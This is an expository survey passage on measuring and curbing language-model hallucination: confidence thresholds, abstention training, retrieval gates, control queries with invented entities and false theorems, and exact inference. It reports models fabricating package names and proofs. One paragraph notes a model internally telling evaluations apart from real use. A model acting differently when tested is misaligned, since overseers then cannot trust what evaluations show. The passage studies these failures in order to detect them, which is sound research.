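Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer ten times. The semantic entropy is then 0, just as it is for a fact the model has learned perfectly.

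A stricter threshold can't remove such errors. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have an entropy of 0, and the model gets 60 of them wrong. The system must either answer all 400 or answer nothing, so its error rate can't go below 15%. This resembles the collision floor in semantic caching, except that here a wrong answer scores exactly the same as the right ones.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many errors of this kind in Qwen3-4B. They compared semantic entropy with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be right. The AUROC figures for trivia questions were as follows:

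| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |

Neither the probe score nor entropy was best for every model. Among Qwen3-4B's answers with an entropy of 0, the probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. Combining the two scores generally worked better than either alone.

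AUROC can hide a floor on the error rate, because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers. On biomedical questions, no entropy-based score could bring Ministral's error rate down to 15% unless the system abstained on almost every question. When Phillips and colleagues set the threshold for a strict target error rate on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions was well above the target. Part of this gap comes from their scoring, which records the model's ordinary error rate when the system answers nothing. Adding the probe brought the error rate much closer to the target.

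The probe must be trained on questions with known answers, and the results of Farquhar and colleagues suggest that these should resemble the questions the system will face. On the hardest medical questions, neither the probe nor the combination reliably brought error rates closer to their targets than semantic entropy did. Repeated errors are therefore easiest to catch where the designer already has many labelled examples.

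### A penalty that sets the threshold

So far the threshold has been outside the model. Another approach is to make the model itself weigh the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

```
p × 1 − (1 − p) × c
```

This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only when p is above a chosen threshold t, we set t = c/(1 + c) and solve for c:

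```
c = t / (1 − t)
```

A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. At a threshold of 75%, an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. Giving 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores above.

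Some school examinations have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests of language models should also state the penalty in the prompt. In their 2026 version, they tried this on the four frontier models from their SimpleQA comparison. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

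Stating the penalty removed the conflict between accuracy and caution. When the prompt told the models to guess, the consistency check used the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose slightly for all four models. With a penalty of 1 point, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

### Stated thresholds in open models

If a model abstains more often after reading the rule, it may be following the threshold or merely reacting to the mention of abstention. In November 2026, Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these explanations. The main test used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. Half of the prompts included an extra line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average,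 in percent:

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

The extra line had a very large effect, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at 0.9 than at 0.5. One model made inconsistent decisions on about 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. Other changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

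A model might abstain at every threshold because it estimates that nearly all its answers are less than 50% likely to be right. To check whether estimation was the only problem, Moon showed the models their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Some models partly relied on their own estimate instead of the stated probability, which complicates the result. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better in this test, but with the extra line their abstention rates rose by only about three percentage points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

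Moon then applied the threshold outside the models. Each model had to answer every question and then judge its answer with P(True). Moon converted these scores into realistic probabilities, using questions with known answers, and released only the answers above the threshold. When forced to answer, the models were right on about 47 of every 100 questions. The last two columns below follow from Moon's scores and are approximate:

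| Threshold | Method | Questions answered (%) | Accuracy of answers given (%) | Right answers given, per 100 questions | Right answers withheld, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 7 | 82 | 6 | 41 |
| 0.5 | External threshold | 46 | 71 | 32 | 15 |
| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 9 | 84 | 8 | 39 |
| 0.75 | External threshold | 17 | 82 | 14 | 33 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 8 | 81 | 7 | 40 |
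| 0.9 | External threshold | 4 | 89 | 4 | 43 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the external method gave about five times as many right answers and still met the target. At 0.9, it withheld more than 90% of the right answers and fell just short of the target. A strict threshold withholds many right answers when the score can't identify which answers are safe.

These figures also depend on calibrating with questions from the same source. When Moon calibrated on one trivia collection and applied the result to another, the system answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than if it had always abstained. In the opposite direction, the transferred threshold was too cautious, but the system did not score worse than always abstaining. For one model, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat always abstaining at 0.75, but 200 were enough.

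Moon's evidence covers short factual questions and open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The larger frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold.

### Training a model to abstain or selecting its answers

Training could in principle teach a model to apply the threshold itself. Moon trained one of the models, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold not used in training, although it should answer more at a lower threshold. After training on four thresholds, the model mostly did answer more at lower thresholds, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But this behaviour was fragile, as adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share answered at 0.75 to 93%.

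In an October 2026 study using Qwen3-14B, Terven and colleagues compared training the model to abstain with training a separate selector to judge its answers. They trained the model to abstain through reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones according to the threshold. To build the selector, they generated 8,000 answers to training questions, marked them right or wrong, and trained an add-on to the model to predict the mark from the question and the answer. They calibrated the selector on another 500 questions.

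The table gives the results for 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. All figures are per 100 questions except the error rate. The numbers of right and wrong answers follow from the other two columns:

| Method | Answered | Error rate among answers given (%) | Right answers given | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4 | 42.9 | 45.3 | 34.1 |
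| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2 | 23.0 | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Learned selector | 30.9 | 14.5 | 26.4 | 4.5 |

The selector gave about 11 more right answers per 100 questions than calibrated P(True), with almost the same number of wrong ones. Part of this gain comes from the higher threshold, where calibrated P(True) released only two answers out of 2,000. At the lower threshold, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for calibrated P(True).

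The selector still withheld many right answers. Uncalibrated P(True) released about 46 right answers and about 25 wrong ones per 100 questions from the same candidates, so the selector withheld at least 19 right answers per 100 questions, and calibrated P(True) withheld at least 30.

Results varied too much between training runs to show that any of the changes to reinforcement learning helped. Terven and colleagues point to a possible difficulty with training that compares the rewards of several sampled replies to each question. If every reply is an answer, a stricter threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same and the model gets no extra reason to abstain. The model can learn how answering is rewarded relative to abstaining only when some of the replies abstain. Moon cites other work in which models trained for a single penalty beat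 an external threshold when the penalty was high, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better in general.

The selector's advantage only partly carried over to a second dataset, NQ-Open, made up of questions that people typed into Google. The selector answered 9.5% of them, and 43.0% of its answers were wrong, compared with 63.6% for calibrated P(True). Both methods still scored below always abstaining. The grading was harsh because an answer had to match a reference exactly. In a sample of 150 replies from both datasets, human review with help from ChatGPT found that 40 of the 62 answers marked wrong were right. Correcting these labels preserved the selector's advantage on the trivia questions but did not show that it beat always abstaining on NQ-Open. The sample was not random, so it doesn't give an overall rate of grading errors.

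### Gates on retrieved evidence

Many systems search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They then need to decide whether the retrieved evidence is good enough to use. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, analyse a simplified system that either uses the answers stored with the k nearest items or relies on the language model alone. A trust weight measures how close those items are to the question:

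```
trust = average of exp(−distance²) over the k nearest items

use retrieval if:
loss(retrieval) + ζ × (1 − trust) < loss(model)
```

When a question has one right answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that each source gives to that answer. The designer chooses ζ, which sets the penalty for distant evidence.

Suppose 70% of the nearest items have the right answer, and the language model gives that answer a probability of 30%. The loss is 0.36 for retrieval and 1.20 for the model. Let ζ be 2. If all the items are at a distance of 0.2, the trust weight is 0.96 and the penalty is 0.08, so the gate uses retrieval. At a distance of 1, the trust weight falls to 0.37 and the penalty rises to 1.26, so the gate uses the model even though the retrieved evidence is better.

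This rule is a theoretical optimum, because computing the losses requires the true probability of each answer, which a working system has to estimate. The trust weight also depends only on distance, so an outdated answer stored next to the question gets full trust. The gate never abstains. When it rejects the evidence, the user gets the language model's own answer, which may be invented. Choosing the wrong source can therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one, rather than just withhold the right answer.

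Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that can abstain. It averages three numbers between 0 and 1: how often three sampled answers agree, how stable the answer is when the question is rephrased, and what share of the answer's words appear in the documents. The system abstains if the average is below 0.45. The test was small, with ten questions of each of five kinds, and used older OpenAI models.

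The gate withheld no answers to the ten answerable questions. But when two documents contradicted each other and the system should have abstained, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still answered seven times out of ten. The models picked one document and consistently repeated its answer. Agreement was at least 0.67, stability at least 0.46 and word overlap at least 0.26. Even these minimum values average 0.46, which is just enough to pass. Semantic entropy would have the same weakness here, since the answers agree.

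A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all of these errors in the two models, but it also lost one right answer in ten. Adding the gate didn't change their results on these 50 questions. The gate helped the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo more. In a separate test of 100 questions without documents, that model abstained only 62 times with the instruction, but every time with the gate. The test counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true, so it didn't measure how many right answers the gate withheld.

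## Control queries: asking what should have no answer

A control query is a question that the designer knows has no supported answer, asked to measure how often the system answers anyway. The 100 questions that Hintsanen asked without documents are examples. Questions with right answers can't measure this, and most of the calibration questions in the previous section had right answers.

### How much a convincing answer proves

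Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that a convincing output is evidence only so far as it would be rare if the target were absent. The target is whatever the output claims to achieve. For a reasoner, it is a supported conclusion, and a convincing output is a confident answer. They measure the strength of the evidence with a likelihood ratio:

```
likelihood ratio = P(convincing, if the target is present)
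                   / P(convincing, if the target is absent)

odds after seeing the output = odds before × likelihood ratio
```

Suppose a system confidently answers 90% of the questions for which it has support. If it also confidently answers 90% of those for which it has none, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and users can't tell from its confidence whether an answer is supported. If it confidently answers only 1% of the unsupported questions, the ratio is 90. Ordinary test questions measure only the first rate, so control queries are needed to measure the second.

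People tend to underestimate the denominator, the probability of a convincing output when the target is absent, because they count every output they can imagine, including many the system would never produce. In the biblical genealogy, for example, Adam is an ancestor of 821 people, so a system that always answers "Adam" names a correct ancestor for 42% of the others without consulting the record. Kamitani and Shirakawa define the effective number of options as 1 divided by this probability, which gives about 2.4 here, compared with the 1,972 names in the genealogy.

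In the running example, an observer imagines a million possible outputs and assumes that a convincing one would arise by chance one time in a million. The system actually produces a convincing output in 1 of every 50 cases when the target is absent, so the effective number of options is 50. When the target is present, it does so 90% of the time.

```
ratio the observer assumes = 0.9 / (1/1,000,000) = 900,000
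actual ratio               = 0.9 / (1/50)        = 45
```

The observer overstates the ratio by a factor of 20,000. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the logarithm of this factor, about 4.3 in base 10, "phantom evidence". If 10% of outputs are genuine, the observer will be 99.999% sure that a convincing one is genuine, when the correct probability is 83%. If a researcher tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the chance that at least one is convincing without the target is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, so the ratio falls to 2.7 and the correct probability to 23%. What the observer imagines affects the amount of phantom evidence, as Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge, but not the actual ratio.

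Kamitani and Shirakawa apply this to research that reconstructs what a person is looking at from their brain activity. Recent methods use image generators, which can produce a realistic picture even when the brain signal contributes almost nothing. The paper illustrates the problem with assumed probabilities, not measured ones. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, the ratio of the two rates is 1.06, so realism is almost worthless as evidence. A harder test is to use the reconstruction to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones succeed by chance, 1% of the time, the ratio is 90.

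A harder test can still be flawed. In a reanalysis of a published study, reconstructions matched the true picture rather than the alternative in about 75% of pairs, although a separate comparison of the pixels was close to chance. The test had compared the pictures using the same features that the method had optimised. A control should therefore go through the whole procedure, including how results are selected and scored.

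### Five kinds of control

The choice of control determines which failures a designer can detect:

| Control | Example | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | Who are the parents of someone who does not exist? | Answers that fit the type of question, whoever it is about |
| Real names in a false relation | Is Charlie a parent of Bob? | Matches that ignore the order of names or confuse related relations |
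| Deleted supporting fact | Which city is the Eiffel Tower in, once that fact is gone? | Answers taken from similar items or from memory |
| Shuffled links | Who is Dana's parent, after a random reassignment of children? | Answers that reflect how common a name is, or the original links |
| False theorem | Prove that x² > 0 for every real x. | Arguments made to fit the requested conclusion |

Deleting a fact makes a particularly good control for a soft prover. If the knowledge base also states that the Atomium is in Brussels, and the two landmarks have similar embeddings, the prover may answer "Brussels". The designer must first check that no other facts support the deleted one. In the genealogy, someone who descends from Abram through two lines is still his descendant after a link in one line is deleted. An exact program can find such cases if the domain is closed.

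A designer can delete a fact from a language model's prompt but not from what the model has learned. If the model still answers "Paris", the answer is true but doesn't come from the document. This is an error in a system that should report only what its documents contain.

Shuffling the parent-child links keeps all the names and the number of children each parent has, but changes which children belong to which parent. Questions about parents still have answers, but those answers should now match the shuffled links. If the system gives the original answers, it did not get them from the links.

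Many benchmarks combine several kinds of control. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses UnknownBench, which contains questions about false relations between entities, questions about invented concepts, and ordinary questions with a noun replaced by an invented concept.

Controls can be faulty because something the designer invented may actually exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, created 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search still classed 4.6% of a subset as existing. Removing them did not change the findings, but a designer who wants to show an error rate below 1% can't tolerate that many faulty controls.

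### Why easy controls flatter a system

A system can reject a control because something about it looks odd, without checking whether the answer has any support. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests that no program can satisfy as written or that contain a trap, such as a misspelled name. The models invented something in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. The rest were sound in another way, for example because the model corrected the spelling. The rate of invention depended heavily on the type of request:

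| Request | Responses with invented content (%) |
|---|---|
| Use a JavaScript package that does not exist | 94 |
| Use a Rust package that does not exist | 87 |
| Break a well-known limit of algorithms, machine learning or security | 42 |
| Use a real package whose name is misspelled | 14 |
| Solve a classic problem with a changed condition | 5 |

One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a plausible name for a JavaScript package that nobody had published. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the package existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name.

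The researchers also wrote 91 solvable versions of the requests, and the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 attempts. Assuming the models almost always use a real package when asked to, the likelihood ratio for JavaScript packages is about 1/0.94, or 1.06. A model's use of a package is therefore almost no evidence that the package exists. Testing only misspelled names would give a ratio of about 7.

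Larger models recognised famous impossibilities much more often. Models with up to 7 billion parameters invented answers to 84% of theoretical requests, compared with 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, the rate fell only from 100% to 85%. Models also invented answers more often when asked for an example for internal documentation (64%) than when the user claimed to be learning the language (43%).

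A hard control should therefore differ from an answerable question only in lacking support for an answer. The randomly paired social rules that Chanin and Hunter used differ in other ways too.

### Thresholds and the number of controls

To set a threshold, the designer runs the controls through the system and records the score of each answer. Suppose there are 199 controls, and the designer accepts only answers with scores above the second-highest control score. A new question of the same kind then has at most a 1% chance of passing, because each of the 200 questions is equally likely to be one of the top two. Conformal risk control uses the same reasoning.

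Checking the threshold requires a fresh set of controls. The calculation is the same as for the 59 right answers in the previous section. Since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%, a designer who sees no false answers in 300 controls can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n controls, the limit is roughly 3/n, except when n is very small:

| Controls, with no false answers | Upper 95% limit on the rate |
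|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single false answer in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

These limits assume that the controls are independent, but controls built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for the effective number of correlated results, which applies equally to controls:

```
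effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)
```

If every pair of controls has a correlation of 0.1, 300 controls provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 27%. Testing more models doesn't make up for a lack of variety in the questions. In the study by Dasu and colleagues, 33 of the 270 requests misled at least 16 of the 17 models, and ten misled none.

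As with the sets stored as vector sums, even a low rate of false answers can make most accepted answers wrong if most questions lack support. An embedded version of the genealogy that accepted every true ancestor pair and 1% of the others would accept about 38,500 false pairs and 33,945 true ones. If only one question in ten lacked support, the same error rate would make about 0.1% of accepted answers false.

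### Decoys in protein identification

Biologists who identify proteins deal with this problem by estimating the share of false results directly. They break proteins into short chains of amino acids, called peptides, and an instrument measures the masses of each peptide's fragments. A program compares this pattern, called a spectrum, with a database of known peptides and picks the best match. Like a nearest-neighbour search, it returns a match even when the right peptide is not in the database.

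Target-decoy searching adds a false peptide for each real one. The real peptides are the targets, and the decoys are the same chains with their amino acids reversed or shuffled. *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection* (2019) describes the procedure. For each spectrum, the best target match competes with the best decoy match, and the higher score wins. The program reports only target wins above a threshold and uses the decoy wins to estimate how many of them are false:

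```
estimated false discovery rate = (decoy wins above threshold + 1)
                                 / target wins above threshold
```

If 2,000 targets and 19 decoys win above the threshold, the estimate is (19 + 1)/2,000, or 1%. To report as many peptides as possible, the program uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate within the chosen limit. It doesn't need to know how many spectra lack a right answer, because those spectra produce decoy wins as well as false target wins.

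The method assumes that an incorrect match is equally likely to be with a target or a decoy, independently of the other matches. The number of decoy wins then approximates the number of false target wins. According to *Challenging targets or describing mismatches?* (2022), no statistical theory supported this idea when Elias and Gygi first formulated it. Proofs followed in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* (2015). *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion* (2020) adds that a correct match must always beat its decoy competitor.

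The assumption that a wrong match is equally likely to be a target or a decoy can fail in the same way as soft matching. Suppose a sample contains a peptide that differs by one amino acid from a peptide in the database. The database peptide is the wrong answer but closely resembles the real one, while its shuffled decoy does not. Nearly all such errors will be matches to targets, so the estimated error rate will be too low.

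The family program shows why the method doesn't carry over directly to a reasoner. Reversing the names in Parent(Bob, Charlie) gives the decoy Parent(Charlie, Bob). In the nearest-neighbour search for Bob's parent, this decoy scores 0.82, higher than the false match Ancestor(Alice, Bob) at 0.78, so the system would correctly discard the answer "Alice". But if the database also contained the right fact, Parent(Alice, Bob), that fact would only tie with the decoy at 0.82. To adapt the method to stored facts, a designer would need decoys that score as high as real false matches but lower than right answers.

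### Models' answers about invented things

Jung and Gonen tested 23 language models on their invented concepts. Some questions asked whether the concept existed, while others took this for granted and asked what it meant, when it originated or where it came from. The table shows how often some of the models answered as if an invented term were real, in percent:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
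|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 40 | 22 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash explained the meaning of 42% of the invented terms, though it would look fairly reliable on a test that only asked whether the same terms exist. Bigger models did not always do better. When asked for meanings, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered 51% of the time, about twice as often as the 8-billion-parameter version.

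Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, models' abstention rate on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with their rate on rare real concepts and 0.31 with their rate on common ones. Jung and Gonen therefore suggest using invented concepts as a proxy for rare topics, where answers are hard to check. The models had no web access, and the researchers noticed that searching often helped commercial chatbots abstain.

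A model that learns to abstain on questions about invented entities may still hallucinate often about real ones. In October 2026, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reported that the 8-billion-parameter version of a new open language model release abstained on 87.1% of questions about fabricated entities, up from 27.0% for its predecessor. On short questions about real entities, both sizes of the new model still attempted more than 80% and gave hallucinated answers to roughly 60% to 70%. The developers may have trained the model to detect unfamiliar names without making it much better at detecting when it lacks a fact about a familiar one.

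Broader tests include questions that lack necessary information, rest on false premises or have no known answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets of such questions and tests 20 models on them. Larger models were little better at abstaining, or declining to answer. Additional reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training targets.

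### False theorems

Asking a model to prove a false theorem tests whether it will construct an argument for a conclusion because the user asked for one. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) turns problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into 501 false but plausible statements. For example, one statement gives the wrong number as the answer to a problem, and the model is asked to prove it. GPT-5 gave a "proof" in 28.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1%.

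Models were more easily misled when they could not solve the original problem. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version of 20.8% of those it could solve and 47.2% of those it could not. But inability explains only part of the errors. Even Qwen3-4B, a small model, could disprove most of the false statements when asked, yet it tried to prove 55.5% of them when the user presented them as true.

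*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer test, BrokenArXiv, which draws on research mathematics. Since August 2026, its false statements have been conjectures and other published expectations that a recent paper refuted. They are hard controls, because mathematicians had considered them plausible. A response earns no points for claiming a proof, one for silently changing the statement, two for admitting failure or an explicit change, and three for identifying the statement as false. The scores below are percentages of the maximum:

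| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3 | 82.7 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Always abstaining | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2 | 49.7 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

Three of these models scored below a system that always abstains. By contrast, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August statements claimed a proof. Of these, 77 identified the statement as false and 91 stated that the model could not prove it. If the responses were independent, the upper 95% limit on its rate of false proofs would be 1.8%. The true limit is higher because the August edition contained fewer than 168 statements, so some responses must concern the same one.

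Small tests leave much more uncertainty. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) ran a pilot with five false theorems, including "x² > 0 for all real x", which fails only at zero. They worded each theorem five ways and asked eight models whether the 25 statements were true. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 rejected all 25, GPT-4o rejected 21 and DeepSeek V3 rejected 17. If the 25 statements are independent, a perfect score puts an upper limit of 11% on the rate at which a model accepts false statements. If the wordings of a theorem always succeed or fail together, there are only five independent controls and the limit is 45%.

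Thomas and Thomas also built a larger set by making one subtle change to each of 50 true theorems, such as dropping a condition. With paraphrases, the set had 350 false statements and 316 true ones. The two Claude models they tested rejected 93% of the false statements, compared with about 98% of blatant negations.

Rewording a control can change whether it is true. In the same study, GPT-4o often replaced "if" with "exactly when" or a similar phrase, which adds a claim in the other direction. Human reviewers found that 7 of 15 paraphrases of this type had become incorrect. The researchers could find such errors with little effort by looking for paraphrases that most models rejected despite accepting the original.

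### Controls for retrieval and memory

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used controls to test both a scoring method and the systems it scored. The dataset contains 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion. For each test message, labels identify the earlier messages that a good reply needs, and a retrieval method scores a hit if its top five results include at least one of them.

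Three controls replaced the correct labels to check the scoring. The first kept the distances between messages but broke the connection in content, and the second also randomised the positions. These two should expose a method that succeeds only because the required messages tend to be in certain places. The third, called the "broken oracle", used retrieved messages that were known to be wrong. It scored 0.000, as it should, while the correct messages scored 1.000.

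A method that always returned the most recent messages scored a hit 95.9% of the time overall, because people rarely refer to messages from far back in the conversation. When the required message was far back, its hit rate fell to 2.2%, compared with 0.5% for a random choice and 24.8% for keyword search.

The dataset also includes 434 messages that open a new session and need nothing from earlier ones. These messages, and 120 others that refer to nothing earlier, test whether a model brings up the past unnecessarily. Models never did so when given no earlier messages, but they did 29.2% of the time when given messages selected to suit the current one, and 60.8% of the time when given ten chosen without regard to relevance. Labelling the same messages "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat" raised the use of the past by 10 to 14 percentage points, even when nothing from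 the past was needed. Irrelevant evidence can therefore cause errors that a model would not otherwise make.

### Recognition and leakage

A model may learn to recognise tests and be more careful in them than in ordinary use. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the internal representations of its Claude Sonnet 5 model appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Invented names are especially easy to recognise if they all follow the same pattern. Controls made by deleting facts are harder to recognise, because the question is worded the same with and without its supporting fact. Designers can also mix controls into ordinary traffic and phrase them as routine requests.

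Controls can also leak into training data. A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania in 2024. They attributed it to staring at screens and uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server (Tangermann, *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*). Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots might later have told people with sore eyes that they had it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* names ChatGPT as one of them.

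Once such studies are in the training data, the question "What is bixonimania?" is no longer a clean control. An answer that describes the disease is false, but it agrees with the data, so it isn't a hallucination under Bang and colleagues' definition. If the training data instead describes the disease as a hoax, a model can reject it without being any more cautious about other invented diseases.

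The usual remedy is to keep making new controls. Jung and Gonen plan to release their method and list of concepts so that others can generate new concepts. BrokenArXiv's developers draw new statements from recent papers each month and retire old editions. They report that models almost always perform consistently on editions from before and after the model's release, which suggests that leakage has had little effect so far.

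### Answerable twins

A system that refuses every question gives no false answers to controls, and refusing only some questions can also improve a score. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. Between 1.27% and 31.51% of responses, depending on the model, were refusals or contained no usable code. These responses lower the share of all responses with an invented package, but not the share of recommended packages that are invented.

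To prevent this, designers pair each control with an answerable query that is as similar as possible. For example, Dasu and colleagues replaced a nonexistent package with a real one that does the same job. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable mathematics questions and reports accuracy on the first group and abstention on the second. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tested a model on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would fail on more than half.

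Including answerable twins can change how models rank. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had some of the lowest rates of false answers in Jung and Gonen's tests, but they also abstained relatively often on common concepts that do exist, so part of their advantage came from a general tendency to abstain.

A test that uses false theorems also needs true ones, because otherwise a model that called every theorem false would get full marks. Every statement in BrokenArXiv is false, so Petrov and colleagues also test models on the original problems. Gemini 3 Pro solved the most of these, at 64.7%, while GPT-5 solved 58.3% but accepted fewer false statements.

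## Exact inference and independent checking

Thresholds, abstention and control queries are all ways to catch bad answers from a fitted model. A designer can also have a learned part propose an answer and an exact procedure accept or reject it. For example, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. If a language model proposes that 8,051 is 83 × 97, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at those numbers. Wrong proposals waste time, but the multiplication rejects them all.

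### Fitted components on the path to an answer

Rocha and colleagues propose "exactness at inference" as a criterion for when users can rely on a system beyond its training data. The computation the system runs when it answers must have the same structure as the process that produced the data. The formula x² meets this criterion for every x. A network fitted to examples of x² between −3 and 3 fails it even within that range, although its errors there are small.

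The criterion requires more than soundness. A Datalog program with a false rule is still sound, but it fails the criterion because the rule doesn't match the process that produced the data.

A system may find its rules by any method, including gradient descent, random search or guesswork, as long as it executes only those rules when it answers. Its answers need not be yes or no. A program that computes an exact probability from given probabilities meets the criterion, but a neural network that rounds its output to yes or no does not, because the boundary between yes and no still comes from fitting.

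An output inherits the limits of every fitted component whose result goes into it. In a soft prover, every proof that uses a soft match depends on the learned similarities. In some physics models, a neural network learns how a system moves, while hand-written equations keep its energy constant. The energy then stays constant at any distance from the training data, but the predicted motion can still be wrong. If a network only suggests which proofs to try, its result does not go into any answer.

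Logic Tensor Networks fail the criterion. They use logical rules to guide training, but a neural network assigns each basic statement a degree of truth from 0 to 1. To judge whether one unfamiliar person is the parent of another, the system has to run this network on inputs unlike its training examples. It then combines the resulting values with graded versions of "and" and "or". One common version of "and" multiplies them, which gives the right probability only if the statements are independent. In a single toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" each have a probability of 0.5, so multiplying gives 0.25 for "heads and tails", although the coin can't land on both. Rocha and colleagues did not analyse a separate mode in which these networks prove statements by refutation.

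Differentiable inductive logic programming, a method by Evans and Grefenstette, gives each candidate rule an adjustable weight during training so that gradient descent can search among the rules. It then extracts an ordinary logic program and discards the weights. In one test, the training data covered only the integers from 0 to 6, but the learned program worked on integers of any size. Training can still select a wrong rule, but that rule will be wrong in the same way everywhere, and a user can read it.

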